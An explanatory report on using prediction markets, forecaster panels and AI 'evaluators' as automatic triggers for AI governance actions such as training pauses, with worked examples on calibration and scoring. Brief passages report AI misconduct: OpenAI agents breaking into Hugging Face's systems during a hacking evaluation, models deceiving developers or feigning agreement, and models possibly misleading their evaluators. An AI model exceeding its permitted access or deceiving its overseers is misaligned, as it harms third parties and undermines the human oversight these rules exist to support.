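# Prediction markets and forecasts as automatic triggers for AI governance

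## What does it mean for a forecast to trigger an AI governance action?

A forecast trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that a specified action will follow if a forecast crosses a specified level. For example, a hypothetical AI governance rule could require companies to stop training new frontier models (the most capable systems of their day) if the forecast chance of a defined AI disaster within the next year stays above 5% for four weeks. Training could resume when the forecast falls. Some writers have proposed similar rules for AI, with an audit or a pause as the action, and the underlying idea goes back to work on betting markets in the 1990s.

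Whoever drafts such a rule has to settle five things: the question, the source of the forecast, the threshold, the action, and the release. A usable question would define an AI disaster by a number of deaths or a sum of damage, and by how directly an AI system must have caused it. It would also specify the period covered and the body that decides whether a disaster happened, a decision known as resolution. The source may be a market or a pool of forecasters. The threshold is 5% sustained for four weeks, so that a one-day jump does not trigger the action. The action is a stop to new training, which leaves open what happens to training already under way and to models already on sale. The release is the condition that ends the action. "Until the forecast falls" is too loose a condition, because a brief dip to 4.9% would meet it.

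A rule that uses the phrase "within the next year" also needs regular upkeep, because each question has a fixed end date. A question that opens in January and closes in December covers only a few weeks by December, and its probability should fall as the time left shrinks. To keep the horizon at about one year, the operator would have to open a new question every month or so and apply the rule to that one instead.

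### From a price to a probability

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the disaster occurs and nothing otherwise, and trades at $0.12. A trader who puts the chance at 20% expects the contract to pay 20 cents on average, so she expects to gain 8 cents by buying it. A trader who puts the chance at 5% expects to gain 7 cents by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. The two balance at $0.12, which people usually interpret to mean that traders collectively put the chance at about 12%.

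In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) describes how a bank can sell a pair of contracts for $1, one paying $1 if an event happens and the other paying $1 if it does not. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank carries no risk and the two prices should add up to $1. Hanson also notes that money may be worth more to a trader in one outcome than in the other, so the price a trader will pay may differ from the probability they assign to the event. Someone who thinks an AI disaster would wipe out their savings might pay 12 cents for the contract as insurance while believing the chance to be 8%.

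A deeper difficulty is that when traders disagree, the price does not reveal their average belief. Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* shows this for traders who care only about expected profit and who each stake the same sum, all of it on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of *p*, a dollar buys 1/*p* "yes" contracts or 1/(1 − *p*) "no" contracts. Every "yes" needs a matching "no", so the market balances only when the share of traders who think the event is likelier than *p* is itself equal to *p*. At $0.12, 12% of the traders put the probability above 12% and the other 88% put it below, but the price doesn't show how far above or below. The average belief can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², which is 1.4% to 22.6% here. At $0.05, the level in the example rule, the range is 0.25% to 9.75%.

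Those extremes require an unusual mix of beliefs among traders. The bottom of the range, for instance, requires every sceptic to be certain that the event cannot happen. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) answered Manski by giving conditions under which the price equals the average belief, and by showing that the two are usually close under less strict assumptions. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but less adequate for a rule with a sharp threshold, where a gap of one percentage point can decide whether companies may train models.

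### From many forecasts to one

A forecasting aggregate combines people's forecasts into a single probability without any trading. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, users submit probabilities and the site takes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus has also described a more complex aggregate, which gives more weight to people with good records and then "extremises" the result, pushing it away from 50% to correct for systematic human error. Users earn scores instead of trading profits, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the platform is therefore not a prediction market.

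Whether a trigger fires can depend on the formula used to combine forecasts. If five forecasters put the chance of the disaster at 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 30%, the median is 4% and training continues. The mean is 8.6%, raised by the one 30% forecast, and training stops. If the forecaster at 6% has the best record and is counted three times, the weighted median is 6% and training also stops. Modestly extremising that 6%, by raising the odds to the power of 1.2, lowers it to 3.6%, and training continues. Each method has a respectable statistical argument for it, so a legislator who writes "the forecast" without specifying the formula has only partly defined the threshold.

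### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match frequencies: of all the events to which they give 20%, about 20% should happen. Calibration matters a great deal for a threshold rule, because the drafter picks 5% on the assumption that 5% means 5%. It is not the whole of accuracy, though. The Brier score, the most common overall measure, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

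Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If two of ten questions turn out "yes" and Ann gives 20% to all ten, she scores (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16. Ben gives 50% to four questions, including the two that happen, and 0% to the other six, so he scores (4 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.10. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben scores better because he could tell six of the "no" questions apart from the rest.

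The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* rejects a simpler rule, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, because it is not "proper", meaning that honesty is not the best strategy. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects a score of 0.68 if they say 80% and a better score of 0.80 if they say 100%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same person expects 0.16 if they say 80% and 0.20 if they say 100%.

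Metaculus' two aggregates have similar Brier scores across all its questions. According to a reply under *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, the aggregate weighted by forecasters' track records scores 0.122 and the plain community median scores 0.127, though the gap can be larger in particular categories, including AI. Small gaps in Brier scores can hide errors that matter to a trigger. If an event has a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who says 6% has an expected score of 0.0124. That difference is half the gap between the two Metaculus aggregates, yet under the example rule only the 6% forecast would shut down training.

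A market's calibration can also vary with price, subject and time. Racetrack bettors have long been known to overrate outsiders and underrate favourites, a pattern called *favourite-longshot bias*. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 20,000 horse races that found this bias, and warns that good average accuracy does not guarantee calibration near 0% or 100%. If disaster contracts behaved like racetrack outsiders, a price of 5 cents would overstate the danger and the rule would trigger too readily. The bias varies with the setting, so it is an open question whether they do. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, finds that pooling subjects can hide large differences in calibration between them. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million trades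 in Kalshi's sports contracts and found that prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but sharply off as it neared expiry. A drafter would want calibration figures for low prices on a similar subject over a similar horizon, but no long record of that kind can exist for AI disasters.

### Threshold triggers and comparison triggers

The example rule is a threshold trigger because it fires when one probability passes a set level. The danger is the reason to act, and the rule rests on the assumption that the action will help. With a comparison trigger, forecasters assess that assumption by predicting the outcome both with and without the action, and the rule compares the two predictions.

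Markets can estimate the risk both with and without an action. In a conditional market, the exchange refunds all bets unless a stated condition is met, so traders need only consider the cases in which it is. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* gives the example of a decision to move troops, with one estimate of the chance of war if the troops move and another if they stay. Dividing the prices of ordinary contracts is an equivalent method. Suppose a contract paying $1 if governments pause AI training trades at $0.30, and one paying $1 if they pause *and* the disaster happens trades at $0.006. The chance of disaster given a pause is then 0.006 / 0.30, or 2%. If "no pause" trades at $0.70 and "no pause and disaster" at $0.049, the chance without a pause is 7%.

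Added together, the two disaster contracts cost 5.5 cents, so a threshold trigger set at 5% fires. A comparison trigger fires as well, given that the pause goes with a danger five points lower. But now let the disaster contracts trade at $0.0165 and $0.0385 instead. The total is still 5.5 cents and the threshold trigger still fires, while the conditional estimates are 5.5% with a pause and 5.5% without one. Traders see danger and no benefit from pausing, and the comparison trigger stays unfired. (Whether such a gap reflects what the pause would *cause* is disputed, and a later section takes up the dispute.)

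Comparing two prices is hard because both fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the policy. The 2007 revision of Hanson's futarchy paper describes a hypothetical company whose charter requires the board to dismiss the chief executive when the share price conditional on dismissal is "clearly higher" than the price conditional on keeping them. Under its suggested test, the highest offer to buy in the dismissal market must exceed the lowest offer to sell in the other market for 90% of the last week of a quarter. In a later essay, *Futarchy Details*, Hanson prefers to use a statistical model to separate real price movements from noise, and to approve a proposal only when the model gives enough confidence that the gap is not due to chance.

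### How far the forecast binds

So far the example has assumed that training simply stops. A government could give the same forecast much less power, or slightly less.

| Degree of bindingness | What follows once the forecast has stayed above 5% for four weeks | If officials then do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The regulator may weigh the figure along with everything else | Training continues |
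| Duty to respond | The regulator must publish, by a deadline, what it will do and why | Training continues, and the regulator is in breach of its duty |
| Default with override | Training must stop unless a named official orders otherwise | Training stops |
| Full automation | Training must stop, and no official has the power to prevent it | Training stops |

Much of the practical difference is in the last column. Under advice or a duty to respond, no company is affected until someone makes a decision, so companies benefit from delay. Under a default, training stops unless the minister publicly signs an order allowing it to continue, while the forecast is in the news. Full automation removes that choice, but people still write the question, run the market or forecasting pool, rule on resolution and enforce the stop, and the legislature can repeal the rule. Hanson's company charter belongs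 at the automated end because the board has no discretion once the price test is met.

### Where the idea comes from

A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each option, whose prices choose the option or advise on it. For example, a market could estimate the crime rate if gun control were adopted. *Decision Markets* (Hanson, 1999) presented these markets as a replacement for much of the policy-advice industry. A year later, Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government based on the same principle. Voters, through their representatives, would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement, and betting markets would choose the policies. Under the basic rule, a proposal becomes law when a betting market estimates ("clearly estimates" in the 2007 text) that it would raise expected welfare.

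The argument for trusting speculators with this is partly about incentives and partly about consistency. Hanson's short manifesto *Futarchy* argues that people who know they lack expertise stay out of the market, and those who wrongly think they have it lose their money and leave. The consistency argument is that economists already recommend policies because statistical studies link them to growth, and speculators can read those studies too, so a market estimate should be at least as good a basis for a recommendation. Both points assume that markets gather information better than the alternatives do, which is an empirical question. In *Statement on Prediction Markets* (2007), Arrow, Sunder and colleagues, 25 scholars in all and most of them economists, supported the general idea, saying that using these markets as forecasting tools could substantially improve decisions.

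Hanson also proposed smaller steps than futarchy. The most modest is to legalise decision markets and let officials consult them. A bolder one would let markets veto legislation. The legislature would maintain an official measure of welfare, and a bill could not become law if the market's estimate of welfare with the bill was clearly lower than its estimate without it. This veto is fully binding, but it can only stop bills, not enact them. Like futarchy, it is a comparison trigger. The 5% rule for AI takes from Hanson the idea that a price may bind officials, but it leaves out the estimate of what the action would change.

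## What has been proposed for AI, and why act on forecasts at all?

AI companies already follow rules called capability triggers, which require a fixed response once testers have shown that an AI system has a stated ability. Nobody has to estimate a probability to apply them. Forecast triggers would replace capability triggers or work alongside them, so the case for forecasts depends on what goes wrong when a regulator waits for an ability to be demonstrated.

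### Rules that wait for a demonstration

The usual form is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky set out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a specified capability, the developer must have specified risk mitigations in place. For example, if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer must have safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. In a follow-up on "tripwire capabilities", Karnofsky (2024) includes a commitment to delay deployment as a last resort. The form appeals to companies and governments because they can prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing development before any model poses them.

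OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy dating from December 2023, shows how such a rule works in 2026. It grades models by their dangerous abilities, and the grade above "High" for hacking is "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

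In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that further tests had led OpenAI to rate the model Critical, that the company had delayed parts of its development and release over several weeks, and that it now judged the safeguards good enough for a release. Astra launched on 3 September, Mathrubhumi reported. The trigger had therefore fired 27 days before the launch, when OpenAI suspected but had not proved that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, interpreted the tests, chose the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient.

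### The argument from lead time

The economist Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, objects to capability triggers because an ability can be demonstrated only once it exists. He argues that demonstrated capabilities may be poor proxies for danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change in some ability that nobody was measuring.

How much a late warning matters depends on the harm. If the danger comes from customers' use of the model, a company can delay the release until its safeguards are ready, with little harm to the public. Early warning matters most for harms that can happen without a release, such as theft of the model, an accident during testing, or a model that speeds up the development of its successors inside the lab. Suppose a lab needs 60 days to build defences against theft. If it starts when a test reveals the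 danger, the model is unprotected for 60 days. If a forecast prompts the lab to start 40 days before the test, the model is unprotected for only 20. However, some forecasts will prompt expensive preparations for an ability that never arrives.

OpenAI has already had an accident of this sort. During a hacking evaluation, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. Astra, the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, was not involved, so the break-in happened with a model that had not set off the Critical trigger.

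Hacking is also where outsiders have measured AI capabilities most closely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks known as cyber ranges and directs models to break into them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. The attack would take a human about 20 hours, and the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders, and AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

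AISI's next results, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from May, show how a capability can go unmeasured. A newer version of the same model beat The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. A rule that required one test per named model would have missed the improvement. Meanwhile, AISI's separate set of shorter tasks had become too easy. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and the best models solved the long ones almost every time. AISI could still compare models only because it limited how much text each could process per task. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate how long a task the models could handle.

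AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, there were 23 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. When AISI published the result, GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for almost three months. A public rule triggered by that announcement would therefore have taken effect long after the launch, although OpenAI's internal rule had taken effect before it.

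The Zero Energy test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models behaved in ways it had not seen before. Even after a generous discount for the test conditions, progress was fast. AISI reported a complete success against a hardened network less than eight months after reporting a partial success against a weak one. Models completed Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, so there were no earlier partial results on that test to serve as a warning.

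This is good evidence that demonstrations come late, but much weaker evidence that forecasts come early, because AISI's forecasts were also late and would not have set off a trigger based on them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Progress also exceeded AISI's wider forecasts, which staff had been revising upwards all year, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

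Abaluck would answer that his forecasters work inside the labs, where they can see training runs and research notes. The Astra episode gives that answer limited support. In its August announcement, OpenAI traced the alarm to internal evaluations from "the past few days". If the lab's notes contained earlier signs, a forecaster with access to them could have gained weeks or months. Otherwise, even the best-placed people had only a few days' notice of the evidence, and an evaluator would have had little more.

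For some harms, there is still time to act after a dangerous capability is demonstrated in a closed model, because attackers would need a model they can download and modify. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, these open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by 6 to 10 months. AISI has since measured narrower gaps, and it cautions that the gaps do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in closed models' capabilities.

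### Why a demonstration is easier to act on

The best argument for capability triggers is that other people can check the evidence. During one evaluation, Astra discovered two unknown software flaws and used them in a working attack. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that they exist whatever their views on AI risk. A forecast can't be checked this way. If a company faces a shutdown because the forecast is 6%, it can reply that the true figure is 3%, and a year without a disaster would be consistent with both.

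A rule that applies only once a model can do something alarming is also politically easier to adopt. It doesn't require anyone to give up current work because of a prediction, so people who disagree about the size of the risk can support it. A later pause also gives safety researchers more capable models to study. Both advantages depend on the pause starting before the harm does.

Demonstrations are harder to dispute than forecasts, but people do dispute them. OpenAI's definition of Critical relies on words such as "many" and "hardened", and outside results leave room for argument about both. AISI judged that its findings supported the Critical rating. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. A company that wanted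 to avoid the Critical rating could have cited the Elite result.

A visible demonstration does not guarantee a response either. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI system that deceives its developers or feigns agreement with their goals. It argues that models have now met or nearly met these conditions, and that companies should pause. Hindsight makes it easy to choose conditions that have come true, so the essay does not prove that anyone broke a promise. It better supports writing conditions down early, whether the condition is a capability or a probability.

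Supporters of capability triggers answer the lead-time argument by proposing to set the trigger well below the dangerous level. OpenAI's High grade, which sits below Critical, worked somewhat like this. The company deployed its first model rated High for hacking in February 2026 and could not rule out Critical in August, so the lower grade gave about six months' notice.

However, setting such a safety margin also requires a forecast of how quickly models will cross it. AISI tracks progress by the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on beat both trends. A trigger set three doublings below the danger level would have given 24 months' warning at the November estimate,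 but the same trigger would have given only about 14 at the February estimate. A forecast trigger would make the guess about speed public, so people could score and update it.

### Abaluck's proposal

Abaluck's paper, from June 2026, describes a forecast trigger in which AI models make the forecasts. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting models on top of different companies' frontier models. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier lab. They would run in secure environments with no outgoing network connection, because a lab would otherwise risk exposing its secrets to the rival whose model was inspecting it. Only the probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator would leave these environments.

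Each evaluator would independently estimate the chance of particular disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the lab continues its current and planned work. In Abaluck's example, which has a longer deadline, the evaluator assumes that OpenAI makes a future GPT-7 generally available by June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The evaluator then estimates the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. Because the forecasts assume the lab follows its plans, a lab could lower the estimates by changing those plans, which is the effect Abaluck intends.

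The results would appear on a dashboard, and a rule fixed in advance would reduce them to one headline figure. Abaluck suggests it could be the highest of the separate risks. If the dashboard showed 2%, 3% and 4% for three unrelated disasters, that rule would give 4%, while a rule based on the chance of at least one disaster would give about 8.7%.

Labs above a certain size would need authorisation for any training run or deployment whose forecast risk exceeded a set level. Abaluck considers the most natural response to be a pause in frontier development, followed by an extensive audit by humans. Work could restart once the forecast of the risk from resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. The pause could last indefinitely, because an evaluator has no reason to lower its estimate unless the audit uncovers reassuring facts, the lab changes its plans or the outside world improves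 its defences.

Abaluck chose models over markets because a model can update its forecasts constantly and cover many events, whereas a public market needs enough traders on every contract. He would still give the evaluators market prices. By his analysis, the best models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. He would therefore supplement the evaluators' forecasts with less frequent ones from superforecasters until the evaluators are as accurate.

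Abaluck also says the evaluators would have to show that they can outperform superforecasters and prediction markets on two kinds of question. The first concerns events that happen often, such as the release dates of flagship models and the scores of unreleased models on benchmarks. The second concerns developments that might precede a catastrophe, such as biosecurity failures short of a disaster or the ability of models to improve other models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human, and Abaluck asks whether evaluators could have predicted results like that. Passing these tests would show that inside information helps with frequent events, but not that a 5% forecast of a biological disaster is accurate. Labs, or the models under assessment, could also mislead the evaluators.

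Abaluck writes that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action and that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown, but he leaves the exact threshold to separate analysis. He acknowledges that a regulator should, in principle, want to know how much each possible response would reduce the risk, which is what a comparison trigger would be based on. He settles for a threshold trigger, which uses a simpler forecast, because estimates of that reduction would depend heavily on the details of each response. A regulator could therefore learn from his dashboard that something must be done, but not what. The proposal nevertheless makes a pause the default.

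### Designs that leave the decision to people

In another design, the United States would commit in advance to a one-month halt in frontier AI development at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI makes technology advance many times faster than before. A panel of leading experts, guided by technical benchmarks, AI investment figures and economic indicators, would decide whether that moment had come. If it had, the pause would begin automatically. During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on matters such as AI development, new weapons and resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well.

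The panel is meant to catch what the benchmarks miss, and it could also decline to act on an anomalous score, but companies and governments would know whom to lobby. The halt is also hard to time, because it should begin before AI is seriously dangerous or one country is far ahead, but late enough for politicians to accept that the change is close. If progress went from ordinary to explosive within weeks, the delegates might arrive too late. A halt that took effect immediately would help, provided the panel had recognised that it was time to act.

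*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, 2026) proposes that AI labs, large technology companies and philanthropists fund prediction markets on AI capabilities and on employment and wages in particular occupations, one, two and five years ahead. A student could consult the prices before choosing a career, and a government before designing a retraining scheme, but no price would automatically trigger any action.

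They explain why these markets are missing, which matters to anyone hoping to base a trigger on one. Few firms yet want to insure themselves against AI's effects on jobs, so there is little natural demand. A trader in a five-year contract also ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. With few traders, prices are erratic and a single large order moves them, which keeps other traders away. They propose that sponsors pay people to post offers to buy and sell, but say it is an open question how much sponsorship would produce informative prices.

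They would also reject some of the contracts that a disaster trigger needs. They think a contract must depend on something observable, which "caused by AI" is not, so they would settle contracts on official employment statistics without specifying how much of the change was due to AI. Abaluck's example requires a ruling that a particular model was a substantial cause of a million deaths. Investigators might well be able to establish that after a real attack, but traders would have to bet on the ruling beforehand.

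### What is in force

OpenAI's framework is in force and has delayed real work, but it is a company policy triggered by capabilities. When Zero Energy fell, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to take steps such as fixing vulnerabilities within hours and taking outdated systems offline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The evaluators, the convention and the sponsored markets are proposals. Abaluck says labs could pilot his scheme and regulators would eventually have to impose it, but he names no lab or government that has adopted it. The closest precedents he cites are frameworks, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, that call for forward-looking estimates of risk before a model is deployed.

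## How accurate are prediction markets, forecasting crowds and AI forecasters?

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket now exchange billions of dollars a month. If that much money makes prices accurate, a government could take the forecast for an AI trigger directly from an exchange. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) checked how accurate the prices have been. Its author built Google's current internal prediction market, was Metaculus' chief technology officer, and now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts. He therefore stands to gain if readers prefer AI forecasts to market prices, and he used FutureSearch's tools to sort the markets.

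### Trading volume and accuracy

He began with about 194,000 markets, made up of everything on the two exchanges from January 2024 to early March 2026 and a sample of older Kalshi markets. Removing subjects such as sports, cryptocurrency prices, celebrities and weather left 13,500. From these he kept 6,797 that might inform decisions other than bets, such as markets on the risk of a war or the fate of a tariff. For the 5,703 of these that had settled, he compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes, using the Brier score and a measure of calibration error.

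Markets with more trading had more accurate prices only when they lasted 90 days or longer, as about a quarter of the sample did. He found no statistically significant link in shorter markets. He suspects that the busiest short markets attract people who bet for entertainment, and that experts take time to arrive. A few people may also place most of the money, in which case a large volume does not mean a large crowd.

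A one-year disaster question would belong with the long markets, so the result gives mild support for having sponsors subsidize trading. But it is only a correlation. Traders may put more money into questions on which good information already exists, in which case a subsidy would increase volume without improving accuracy. Although the exchanges have grown, the useful markets stopped becoming more accurate in early 2025. Their monthly volume peaked at $534 million around the 2024 US election and is now about $466 million, while the median market has shrunk from $81,000 to $42,000.

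Thin markets can fail when people most need a warning. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on Covid-19 cases and vaccination, which attracted about $8,000 each. One was on whether Germany's case count would pass 35,000 in the week ending 28 December. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, too low to fire a trigger set at 5%, but the count did pass 35,000. A single miss is weak evidence about calibration, but the analysis lists it among several big misses in these markets.

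On AI, the author counts dozens of markets with about $25 million in total volume, on questions such as which lab will have the top model on a given date. Their main defect is the choice of questions rather than a shortage of money, since even a hundred markets would average $250,000 each. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" markets cover too short a period to guide a decision. Kalshi also settles them by the rankings on Arena, a website where users vote for the answers they prefer, and the author complains that AI experts do not regard this as a credible measure. A price in these markets estimates the chance that users will prefer a given model, so it could not serve as an estimate of the chance of a disaster.

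### Markets against panels and simple models

The analysis could not compare the exchanges with Metaculus because they shared too few questions. Other researchers have compared methods on the same events and often found small differences in accuracy. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a 2010 study that included sports results. A model that used home advantage and each team's win-loss record was 0.8 percentage points more accurate than one that used only home advantage. A prediction market added another 0.4 points. The market may have added little because sports leagues work hard to keep matches unpredictable.

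Picking good forecasters can make a larger difference. Mellers and colleagues (2015, *Perspectives on Psychological Science*) found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen and which would not, as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times. If that advantage held for AI disasters, a panel of superforecasters could give a regulator eight more months of warning than an ordinary panel.

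The most direct recent comparison of a panel with market prices comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuously updated test of AI forecasters. In July 2024 the institute collected forecasts from 39 superforecasters, who could see the current market price on each market question. Dominus (2026) recalculates the scores in a forum post, *The Copier Line*, for the 57 market questions that have since resolved. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. "Market" here loosely includes Metaculus' crowd forecast and the play-money site Manifold as well as Polymarket.

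The sample is small, at 57 questions, and the statistical interval for the superforecasters' lead barely excludes zero. Still, the result suggests that a regulator could use both a market price and a panel, by showing the panel the price as these superforecasters were shown it. The regulator would then have to remember that the two are not independent, since an error in the price can carry over into the panel's forecast.

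### The record on AI progress

Skill at forecasting elections and interest rates has so far carried over badly to AI, so it is not yet enough for an AI trigger. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists, to forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found the superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall.

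Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. They had forecast how well the best models would do by June 2025 on three standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that the results surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the specialists. In a separate study, the institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters about AI and epidemics. Most of the experts expected AI to reach a critical threshold in 2030 or later, but it had already done so in early 2025.

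The institute's monthly panel of AI experts and superforecasters ran into the same problem within weeks. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel to forecast the longest software task that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 hours from the superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the progress the panel expected over eight months had already happened.

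Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and at forecasting itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, meaning one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Zvi's *AI #196* notes that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus users in July gave a 15% chance that an AI would win that summer's Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, and an AI won. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that in February the median superforecaster expected AI to pass the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench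 by 2028. The institute announced probable parity five months later.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022: superforecasters 2.3%, specialists 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 |
| Best AI scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY by June 2025 | 2022: specialists gave the scores actually reached a 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% chance | Progress faster than expected on all three |
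| AI crosses a critical threshold in biology | Most biosecurity experts: 2030 or later | Crossed in early 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Spring 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI passes superforecasters on ForecastBench | February 2026: median superforecaster, by 2028 | Probable parity in July 2026 |
| AI wins the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup | July 2026: Metaculus users 15% | Won on 5 September 2026 |
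| AI solves a Millennium Problem in 2026 | Summer 2026: top human and AI forecasters 5% | Solved in November 2026 |

All of these errors run in the same direction. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the same ordering. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Allowing six to 18 months for what the leaders promised within six would have worked well. Todd's own published forecasts from March 2025, which critics had called hype, also underestimated the pace.

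The table probably makes forecasters look worse than they are, because people write more about surprising successes than about breakthroughs that failed to arrive on time. The institute's questions avoid this bias because it fixed them in advance. AI abilities also tend to improve together, so a forecaster who misjudged the general pace once would miss on mathematics, biology and software at the same time. Some of the experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted think forecasters made only that one mistake and may do better in future. Others suspect the method. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little for the present, which works badly when the subject is changing quickly.

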